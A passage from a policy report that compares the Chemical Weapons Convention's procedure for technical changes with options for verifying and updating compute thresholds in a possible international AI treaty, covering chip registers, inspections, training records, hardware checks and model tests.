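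But he also notes that members accept these missions to different degrees, and a state that rejects one can refuse to work with it. The team had no access to Syria or its officials in 2024, but that February it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Islamic State had fired mustard gas at the town of Marea in 2015. Another new body, the Declaration Assessment Team, had raised 26 issues about Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014, and only seven were resolved by the end of 2024.

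A change under Article XV is slower than a Conference decision but leaves less room for this kind of refusal. The new entries in Schedule 1 bound every member on the same day, including those that had disliked the proposals. A Conference decision can add a method of investigation within months, but a government can then dispute whether the Convention gave the OPCW that power, as well as the facts.

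Limited money and staff can also delay improvements that need no rule change. In 2024 the Secretariat paused work on a new data analysis tool, about 60 per cent finished, because it had other priorities. The replacement for its industrial declarations software was 40 per cent complete at the end of that year, and delivery was planned for the end of 2026.

### Scientific advice and artificial intelligence, 2024–2026

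The 2020 additions are the latest changes in the OPCW's consolidated text of the Convention. The Scientific Advisory Board had raised the possibility of revising the Schedules in its report for the 2018 review conference, for reasons unrelated to the Salisbury attack. In recent years much of the OPCW's scientific work has turned to AI.

The OPCW is interested in AI because it could help someone design or make a toxic chemical, and because it could help the OPCW detect one. Research on Novichok agents already shows how these uses overlap. Kelle cites a 2022 paper in which Jeong and colleagues used a machine learning model to predict the toxicity and vapour pressure of suspected agents. Such predictions could help members decide whether an untested chemical belongs on Schedule 1, which was one of the points in dispute in 2019. A weapons maker could also use them to choose which unlisted related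 chemicals to try.

The Director-General discussed AI with outside experts in April 2024. The next month the Scientific Advisory Board heard briefings on subjects including machine learning, laboratory automation and persistent nerve agents, and recommended a temporary working group on AI. The Director-General agreed in July, and that month the Council made emerging technologies a permanent agenda item for its regular sessions.

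Morocco and the OPCW then held a conference on AI and the Convention in Rabat in October, with 57 experts. OPCW (2025) reports that participants discussed both risks and opportunities, and stressed that all regions should benefit and developing countries should be able to use AI to carry out the Convention. The results of the OPCW's own research competition help explain this emphasis. Of the 22 proposals it received in 2024, 15 came from the group of Western European and other states and none from Africa. The OPCW chose to fund four, with the work to be done in 2025.

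The working group began on 1 January 2025, according to OPCW (2025). Its questions, as OPCW (2026) sets them out, included what AI makes possible that was not possible before, which tools the OPCW could use, how to govern them responsibly, and what signs might reveal misuse. Four subgroups divided the work:

- predicting, synthesising and producing chemicals
- curating and protecting data, and keeping them reliable
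- using data for prediction and combining them from different sources
- simulation and training

CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* dates the group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to 3 March 2026 and records an OPCW press release about it on 11 March. The report came out 641 days after the Board recommended setting up the group, slightly longer than the 600 days members took to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

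The time went into producing non-binding advice. The Secretariat can follow some of it by changing its own working methods, and the Council or the Conference can adopt other parts by decision. If following the advice requires changing the Schedules or the Verification Annex, a member state would first have to propose the change, which would start the Article XV timetable.

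## What an AI agreement would have to check, and how fast the methods go out of date, 2024–2026

An AI agreement would need a fast procedure like the one in Article XV only if its own rules went out of date quickly. No treaty yet limits how developers train AI models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. But researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could check.

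*Summary* (2026), a plain-language overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that verifying an AI agreement would require knowing where the AI chips are, what their owners use them for and what the resulting models can do. MIRI has also drafted a treaty against building superintelligence. Most proposals concentrate on the chips, because computing power (compute) depends on physical hardware, unlike the data and algorithms that developers also need. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, which draw a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

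Two detailed studies disagree about how soon states could verify an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024, for MIRI) argues that verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues 2025, Oxford University) concludes that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computation but could after five years of serious effort.

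The gap comes largely from different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, so inspectors with physical access can make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that any check must protect those secrets.

The table lists the main methods. Ansari rates hardware methods on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (needs engineering), needs research (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative. The rating for model tests follows Scher and Thiergart.

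| Method | Requirement it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | States declare all their large computing sites | Near-term |
| Inspections | Declared chips stay where they are and do permitted work | Deployable now |
| Records of training runs | No run exceeds the compute threshold | Needs research |
| Checks built into hardware | Chips stay within limits on their use or location | Mostly needs research |
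| Tests of finished models | A model lacks a dangerous ability, or has passed a required safety test | Early |

### Counting chips

Under a register, each state would declare its AI chips and data centres when it joined, and inspectors would count them. The treaty organisation would then track every new chip from the factory to a declared site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this workable because the supply chain depends on so few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

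The register would be incomplete at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15 per cent of the chips.

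States could practise verification by enforcing export controls, which already require them to find out where chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists checks that an AI agreement could later use. Comparing a buyer's declared use of the chips with its line of business is fairly established, while asking a buyer at short notice to send chips back would be new.

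New kinds of chip would force states to revise the register's definitions. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming graphics cards out of their analysis, but Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. The unit of measurement can also become outdated. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in simple arithmetic operations grew 2.6 times. A limit on how much AI work a site can do would therefore need a new unit, but a limit on the number of chips would not.

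### Finding undeclared sites

A register covers only what states declare or investigators can trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the US research organisation RAND, therefore treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, much as the Convention distinguishes challenge inspections from routine ones.

Researchers measure a site's size in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary commercial buildings.

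They conclude that as the compute threshold falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other checks. The figure of 10,000 chips is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried.

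### Inspections

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if states allowed access. Ansari agrees that ordinary inspections need no new technology, but notes that the most demanding kind, combining short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

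The minimum size of site that inspectors visit is the rule most likely to need revision, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several places. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but Scher and Thiergart expect that sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres.

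Lowering the minimum size of data centre to be inspected would greatly increase the work. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres of all kinds at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the OPCW's 2024 pace of 200 industrial inspections a year, visiting each site once would take about two to seven years for the larger group and 50 to 150 years for all sites above 0.1 megawatts (arithmetic from these figures). Many of the sites hold no AI chips, so a good register would shorten the list.

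If inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires the owner to switch them off. Inspectors or approved devices must then confirm that the chips stay off. This check needs hardly any updating, but the owner loses the use of the chips.

### Records of training runs

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters as it processes data. A developer can save copies of the parameters at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector can then rerun a few of these intervals and check whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. A genuine run should pass, but Baker and colleagues list detecting records designed to deceive this test among the unsolved problems.

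Repeating part of a run means handling a developer's most valuable secrets, so the inspector would need a computing site that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues list building such sites among the remaining tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record would be raw evidence of what the chips did, and inspectors would still have to decide whether the work complied with the rules. They would learn nothing from it about undeclared chips.

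Inspectors can rule out a forbidden run without checking all of a data centre's work. The operator can log the work, let inspectors verify most of the log, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for such a run. (One chip running for an hour is one chip-hour.) A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unverified. If a forbidden run needs at least 2 million chip-hours, the site could not have done one that month.

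New ways of training would force changes to these records. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main training run, but say that states may later have to examine the further training that follows it, or the computation a model uses to answer questions. Developers can now improve a model substantially at both stages, so an accurate record of the main run could leave out much of what made the model capable.

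Rules on research methods would be harder still to keep current. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a limit on synthetic training data, meaning data that AI systems produce. Inspectors could check a developer's training data with software that detects AI-written text. The software would presumably need frequent updates, because each new generation of models writes differently.

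### Checks built into hardware

Some proposals would have chips monitor themselves, for example by counting their own operations or by shutting down unless their licence is renewed. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a challenge from a trusted server. The server times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and rates the software version as near-term.

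Counting operations is further off. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A rival state would also have to trust the chips, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

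They prefer separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, for example by recording the data that passes between them. Manufacturers could make such devices in older, simpler factories under joint supervision. Harack and colleagues think some might take only several months of focused work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart were more cautious about one design, a tamper-proof guard processor attached to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years. In April 2026 Ansari still classed that design as "needs research".

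A security flaw is the most obvious reason to revise a hardware check. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's protected computing environment, SGX, which serves a similar purpose on ordinary processors. States could vote under the treaty to require a better design within months, but manufacturers would then need years to replace the old chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections between chips by putting them in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would be enough for answering users' questions but too slow for training one model across many groups. The limit works only as long as training needs fast links, and developers are steadily reducing the amount of data that chips must exchange.

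### Tests of finished models

A treaty could also regulate what a model can do. One rule that Baker and colleagues discuss would require developers, before widely deploying a new model, to test how much it increases access to weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model is the deployed one, protect both sides' secrets during the test and use a test that measures the right thing. Existing security features on AI chips could help with the first two. Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing is still at an early stage.

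These tests go out of date faster than any other method. Most AI benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The best models then solve nearly every problem, so their scores no longer show which is more capable.

Two coding benchmarks are recent examples. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, as a useful measure of coding ability. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and that more than half of the 138 problems it audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In July it also withdrew its endorsement of SWE-bench Pro.

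METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a treaty required a review of any model that could do a 40-hour job on its own, the requirement would remain clear, but those tasks could not reliably show which models it covered.

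A replacement test would need to include tasks much longer than AI can complete today. Ho and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every five months. If that trend held for 600 days, as long as the Novichok change took, the length would grow about 15 times, from 16 hours to roughly 250. A test proposed today with a ceiling of 100 hours could be obsolete before it took effect.

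Combining many benchmarks makes saturation less of a problem. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that harder tests can still measure progress once models reach top scores on easier ones. Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Capabilities Index. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends the index for tracking the speed of progress because it keeps working as long as some of its benchmarks remain unsaturated.

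Basing a treaty rule on a combined score has drawbacks, though. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases where nothing had changed. A combined score can also hide differences between fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score, 166, but placed it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. A rule about hacking ability could miss the more relevant model if it used only the overall score.

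### A fixed threshold after 360 and 600 days

A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation, even though a fixed number of operations looks more durable than a test. If their methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then *d* days after states agree on the limit, a run at the limit can achieve what would have taken *g*^(*d*/365) times as much computation on the day they agreed.

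The table applies this formula to the 360 days an unopposed change takes under the simplified procedure and the 600 days of the Novichok case. The last column shows how long it would be before a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with a tenth of the chips. The results in all three columns are calculated and assume steady progress.

| Efficiency gain per year | Value of a run at the limit after 360 days | After 600 days | Days until a tenth of the chips is enough |
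|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 times | 3.1 times | 1,213 |
| 3 times | 3.0 times | 6.1 times | 765 |
| 6 times | 5.9 times | 19 times | 469 |
| 10 times | 9.7 times | 44 times | 365 |
| 50 times | 47 times | 620 times | 215 |

The rate in the 3-times row is close to an older estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a similar rate, about 3 times a year, from the falling cost of running openly available models.

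The 6-times row comes from Ho and colleagues in December 2025. They compared models within families trained with the same recipe and found that ability, on their scale, rises by 0.168 points each time compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They also found that better methods added 0.297 points a year at the same level of compute. A year of better methods therefore raised ability as much as multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

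This result depends heavily on the first figure, which could be estimated for only three families of four models each. The central estimates for the three families were factors of 5, 4 and 20 a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. At a factor of 1, the threshold would not go out of date at all.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the study's lead author, gave a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one is meant to include the training done after the main run. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and thought much of the gain might come from better data. He also worked on the 2024 estimate, so the three figures are not independent.

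MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, based on the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. This may be the more relevant measure for a treaty, because a later developer only has to match a model that once needed a review. But the figure relies on subjective weights for the different levels and on estimates of training compute, which developers often do not publish.

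Progress may not be steady either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. The gains were also much larger for big training runs than for small ones. A threshold could therefore work for years and then become much less useful after one discovery.

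The table shows how quickly the requirement goes out of date, rather than the methods for checking it. Inspectors could go on checking an unchanged limit, but it would allow ever more capable models. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 5 × 10^23 after 600 days to keep the original level of protection. That lower limit would be harder to check, because a run that once took 100,000 chips would take about 5,300, which is below the size at which satellites reliably find a site.

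Verified logs would also have to cover more of a site's work. The 360,000 unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example were too few for a forbidden run when one took 2 million. If the compute needed for an equivalent run fell 6-fold a year, they would be enough after about 350 days; at 3-fold a year, after about 570. By day 600 at the faster rate, inspectors would have to verify about 98.5 per cent of the site's work instead of 95 per cent. States can lower a limit by changing one figure, but verifying nearly all of a site's work could require new equipment.

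States would also have to agree on which way to move the limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari cites a proposal to raise this to 10^26, because more models exceed the limit each year as developers use more compute. The draft AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their outright bans at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. That thousandfold range equals almost four years of progress at a rate of 6 times a year, so the choice of starting point could matter more than the speed of a later revision.

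### What ages more slowly

Counting chips would keep working better than the other technical checks if the threshold fell. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a register tracks each chip, so it works the same way whether a forbidden run takes 100,000 chips or 1,000. They worry mainly about cost, because a lower threshold would bring more owners under the rules.

The register depends on chip production staying concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to last for the coming years, and note that secret factories for advanced chips are not feasible today. But Ansari argues that it may last only about as long as the built-in checks take to develop. Both could be right, since a register could start while production is still concentrated, but chips that count their own operations might arrive too late to benefit from it.

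Methods that rely on people also go out of date slowly. Baker and colleagues propose interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers, neither of which depends on a particular chip or training technique. A whistleblower programme could start with little preparation, but its value would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Harack and colleagues see such methods as a useful second source of evidence but would not let an agreement rest on them alone.

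## Ways to keep AI verification rules in step with AI requirements

States can lower a compute threshold by changing one number, but checking compliance with it may take equipment that inspectors do not yet have. An AI treaty that can be changed quickly could therefore still have thresholds that nobody can verify. The existing texts on AI handle this problem in different ways, and some give far fewer governments a say than Article XV does.

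### Who can change the rules in existing texts

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would run verification.

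The technical body could change both thresholds, the size of data centre that inspectors monitor, and the methods they use. Either Council member could veto a change. The other parties could not vote or object. They could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a company could not be sure when a change had become final. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change is approved if no party objects within 90 days.

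If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the thresholds, the monitored size or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. This emergency power does not cover inspection methods, so a new threshold could take effect before the method for checking it had gone through the ordinary process.

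The draft partly addresses that mismatch by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, with no exception for switch-offs. If inspectors could no longer tell what was happening in Chinese data centres, China could veto the finding that would close them, and the United States could do the same for its own.

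The MIRI team cites Article XV in a note on precedents, which points to the Convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes and suggests that negotiators could add similar language. The note does not discuss the objection period or how members have used it. The team also modelled its challenge inspections on the Convention's. Under the team's proposal, inspectors would get access within 24 hours and could carry out at most 20 inspections a year in one country. The proposed treaty's Council could change that cap by consensus, whereas the Convention's rules on challenge inspections can change only by amendment.

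Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws mainly on Intelsat, an international satellite communications organisation, and is designed to avoid locking in major decisions.

Some proposals also use a threshold to decide who may build a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes one that would let only a joint international laboratory build models above 10^23 operations, and another that would set the limit at 10^24. Changing such a threshold could move work from companies to an international body, so governments could hardly call the change merely technical.

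The European Union's AI Act already sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 51 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change this threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. The Commission does so by delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers given to it by the EU's legislators. It can use the same power to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, so one measure could update both the threshold and the tests that go with it.

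The Commission must first consult experts from every member state, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member governments vote. The act takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three months, and it ends early if both tell the Commission they will not object (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97*, the law firm's copy of the text).

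An objection under the AI Act has more force than one under Article XV because it stops the change altogether. It is also harder to make, since under the EU's founding treaties the Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members and the Council only by a qualified majority. A single government therefore cannot delay an act.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention sets general principles, which each state carries out through its own laws. Its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so additional agreements could add detail. Each state declares how it will apply the convention to private companies and can change that declaration at any time (Council of Europe (2024)).

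This flexibility suits an agreement that leaves out the most sensitive subjects. National defence falls outside the convention, states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and most research on unreleased systems is exempt. A state that changes its declaration affects only its own companies. Under a treaty limiting AI training, rival states would want a say in such a change.

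| Text | Who starts a change | Who decides | Who can object | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, simplified procedure | Any member | Executive Council, or the Conference after an objection | Any member, but the Conference can overrule it | About 360 days by default; 600 for the Novichok agents |
| MIRI draft, ordinary change | Technical body | Technical body | United States or China, by veto | No deadline |
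| MIRI draft, emergency change | Director-General | Director-General, then the Council | United States or China | Immediate, but lapses after 30 days without approval |
| EU AI Act, thresholds | European Commission | European Commission | European Parliament or Council of the EU, either of which can block it | Three to six months after notification, or less |
| Council of Europe convention, application to companies | Each state, for itself | The same state | No objection procedure | At any time |

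### Government talks in 2026

The main talks between governments in late 2026 did not aim at a binding agreement. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has any means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, so both are confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

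The incident channel was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also discuss sharing methods for testing advanced AI systems. That would be a modest start on verification, since states could agree on tests before agreeing on any limit.

President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced the agreement afterwards, but it did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep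 humans in charge of military AI*.

The United States also signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. Such cooperation could help governments trace chips, but the declaration does not restrict what its signatories do with them.

### A lower threshold that needs a new check

To compare the possible designs, suppose an AI treaty copied the Convention's structure, banned training runs above 10^25 operations, and sent inspectors to every data centre with at least 1,000 H100 chips. The MIRI team calculates that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that speed, a run at the threshold would need about 3,900 chips for 30 days, so a cheat would have to split it among at least four uninspected sites to finish in that time.

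As training methods improve, a state proposes cutting the threshold tenfold, to 10^24 operations. A run of that size would take about 390 chips for 30 days, so a developer could do it at a single site that inspectors never visit. The state therefore also proposes that every site with 100 or more chips would have to install a sealed device that records the data entering and leaving the chips, so that inspectors can check many small sites without visiting each one. A site with just under 100 chips would still escape the rule, but it would need almost four months for one forbidden run.

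An optimistic assumption is that the devices work and that operators need 180 days to buy and install them once the rule is final. Ansari cites an estimate that a method relying on new chips could take five and a half to eight years. No change to the treaty's procedure would shorten that by much.

The state submits both proposals on day 0. The most important figure is the number of days when the new threshold applies but inspectors cannot check it.

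### Article XV unchanged, and with shorter periods

If nobody objects, Article XV works well here. Both changes take effect around day 360, and the default 180-day wait gives operators just enough time to install the devices.

If a state objected only to the device rule, the two changes would take effect at different times. Of the two, only that rule would have to be "administrative or technical", and an opponent could argue that it is neither, because it puts new obligations on thousands of small sites. If the state objected on day 180 and the Conference met and approved the rule a year later, the rule would take effect on day 725.

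The new threshold would still apply from day 360. For a year, inspectors would be unable to check it at sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, and one such site could complete twelve forbidden runs in that time. If the timing matched the Novichok case, the gap would be 240 days, enough for eight runs.

The Council could not easily prevent this, because it recommends the date for the threshold before the objection period begins. The state that proposed the threshold could object to its own proposal to send both changes to the same session of the Conference. But if the opponent waited until the last day to object, the proposing state might have no time to respond.

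The most obvious remedy is to shorten the periods. Suppose the Council had 30 days to make its recommendation, states had 30 days to object, and a change to a number took effect 30 days later. If a state objected, the Conference would hold a special session within 30 days. If none did, the new threshold would apply on day 90, four times as fast as under Article XV. The device rule would be final on day 60, but operators would still need 180 days to comply, so inspectors could not use the devices until day 240.

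Shortening the legal periods therefore creates a 150-day gap even if nobody objects, and an objection to the device rule would add 30 days. The new threshold would still take effect much sooner, and a responsible developer would obey it, but one that cheated could complete five or six forbidden runs before inspectors had the means to detect them.

The main argument against shorter periods is that a government's silence is weak evidence of consent if it has not had time to read the proposal. Even with 90 days, Germany nearly objected to the Libyan change, which it supported, because parliamentary time was short. A 30-day period would make such precautionary objections more likely, and each one would trigger a special session. If the US Senate attached a condition like the one it set in 1997 for additions to the Schedules, the President's report on a proposal could arrive on the last day for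 objections.

Early talks might give governments advance notice of most proposals, as many had with Libya's, which would be an argument for shorter periods. But these talks move the delay earlier without removing it, and they help governments with large delegations more than those with small ones.

The AI Act has another solution, which is to end the objection period early if everyone with a right to object waives that right. This could work for a treaty with two or three members, but with 193, a single missing reply would keep the period from ending early. Provisional application, in which states apply a change before it formally takes effect, could also save time, but it would not bind a state that refused to take part.

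### Requiring several objectors

An AI treaty could require ten objections, instead of one, to delay a change. In the example, both changes would then take effect on day 360 even if one state objected to the device rule. If nine other states also objected, the timetable would be the same as under Article XV, and the device rule might not take effect until day 725.

This design would stop a lone opponent from delaying a proposal, but that state probably could not have defeated the proposal anyway. Defeating a proposal in the Conference takes more than a third of the votes, and a state that cannot find nine allies in 90 days is unlikely to find dozens by the next session.

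Requiring more objectors would also deny a lone opponent a hearing, which can matter. If the Convention had required ten objectors in 2019, Russia could not have unnecessarily delayed the joint proposal on its own. But Burundi could not have revived the Russian package on its own either, so a hasty rejection would have been harder to correct.

The greater difficulty for AI is that two countries, the United States and China, matter far more than the rest. Hopes for any global approach to AI safety depend on their cooperation, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Neither would be likely to join a treaty under which its objection alone had no effect.

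Negotiators could let any state with more than a tenth of the declared chips object alone, and let other states object only in groups of at least ten. A state with little at stake could then not delay a change by itself as a favour to an ally. The two rivals would still have the same power to delay each other that Russia had in 2019.

### Fixing what states must show

A treaty could instead state what an operator has to prove and let a technical body decide how. One version would require each operator to account for enough of its computing time that too little is left for a run above the threshold. If a forbidden run needs *R* chip-hours and a site has *T* chip-hours available, the operator must account for a share of at least 1 − *R*/*T*.

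By the MIRI team's figures, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 2.8 million chip-hours and a run of 10^24 takes about 280,000. Over a 30-day month, the operator of a site with 10,000 chips would have to account for 61 per cent of the site's chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^25 operations, and 96 per cent to rule out a run of 10^24. The standard therefore becomes stricter as soon as the threshold falls from 10^25 to 10^24, without any change to its wording.

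The standard would also have to cover longer periods, because a developer could spread a run over several months. Over three months, the operator of the same site would have to account for 98.7 per cent of its chip-hours. A developer could also split a run between sites, so the treaty would need a rule for adding up unexplained time across all the sites that a developer might use together.

In the example, the technical body would start work on day 0 and might choose the recording devices by day 90. Operators would finish installing them by day 270, three months before the threshold took effect under the ordinary Article XV timetable. A state could not send the choice of device to the Conference. Even if the Council had to approve the devices and did so only on day 174, operators would be ready on day 354. The OPCW's Council took 174 days to approve the first reference data for the Novichok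 agents.

The MIRI draft comes close to this design. It requires states to accept continuous verification of how they use their large chip clusters, and lets the technical body choose and update the methods. The MIRI team considers this flexibility necessary because AI changes quickly and unexpected developments could make a method ineffective. But the draft requires "sufficient assurance" without specifying how much evidence is enough, so the technical body would also decide the standard of proof.

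The strongest argument against giving a technical body this power is that its officials could put monitoring equipment into thousands of private buildings without any government voting on it. The smaller group of negotiators in 1992 made a similar point about inspection rules and won the limits in paragraph 4 of Article XV. Operators would also worry that a device that records data traffic could reveal a company's training methods or a military project, and that a more effective replacement could reveal more.

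The treaty could address much of this concern by limiting what inspectors may see and take. The MIRI draft does so in places. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from a training facility, and the state must give them supervised and logged access to training data. Sensitive sites may receive more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, although the draft acknowledges that unequal treatment could make the agreement seem unfair. With such limits in place, the technical body could replace one device with another on its own authority, but it would need the members' approval for a device that collected a new kind of information.

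The only method that can detect a new kind of cheating may exceed the ceiling. States would then have to go back to Article XV, or to an amendment if they had protected the ceiling as strongly as the Convention protects its rules on challenge inspections. Even so, a ceiling may be a better dividing line than "technical" versus "not technical". Whether a device sends data out of the building is a question of fact, while the Libyan case showed how far members can stretch the word "technical".

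States would still dispute whether the technical body had exceeded its powers. Some members of the OPCW have refused to accept investigations that the Conference created by decision, and an AI developer's government could similarly refuse to admit a device. Negotiators could reduce this risk by making refusal a breach. An inspected state that objected to the method could challenge it before the Conference, but would have to install the device in the meantime.

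### Tying the threshold to the check

A treaty could also stop a requirement from changing until a matching verification rule is ready. With this condition added to Article XV, the lower threshold and the device rule would always take effect together, on day 360 if no state objected. If one state objected to the device rule, both could be delayed until day 725.

This removes the gap by keeping the old threshold longer. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the old threshold on day 725 would achieve as much as a run with about nine times the computation on day 0. At six times a year, the factor would be 35. An opponent of the lower threshold could also delay it by objecting only to the devices.

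The Convention has no such condition, so the Novichok agents were on Schedule 1 for months before inspectors had reference data for them. The general-purpose criterion banned them as weapons in the meantime. MIRI's draft has a similar general rule, which forbids developing superintelligence by any means. The draft also treats unauthorised training above the thresholds as an attempt to develop superintelligence.

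But a general ban is weaker for AI than for chemicals. A chemist can often establish that a substance is toxic before anyone uses it. The MIRI team writes that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before training it, which is why the draft limits computation. If inspectors cannot check the threshold, they have little else to look for under the general ban.

There is also a case for letting a threshold take effect before it can be verified, since governments that intend to comply would still follow it, and intelligence agencies or whistleblowers might expose violations. But each state would have to trust its rivals until verification began, and a treaty between rivals needs verification because they do not trust one another.

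The treaty could limit an opponent's power to delay by requiring that a new threshold take effect by day 360 and that chips be switched off at any site that inspectors cannot yet check. A state that objected to the devices would then risk the shutdown of its own data centres. But small data centres in every other state would face the same risk, including those that universities and hospitals use, although their owners had no part in the dispute. The rule would also need protection from the kind of veto that weakens the MIRI draft's version.

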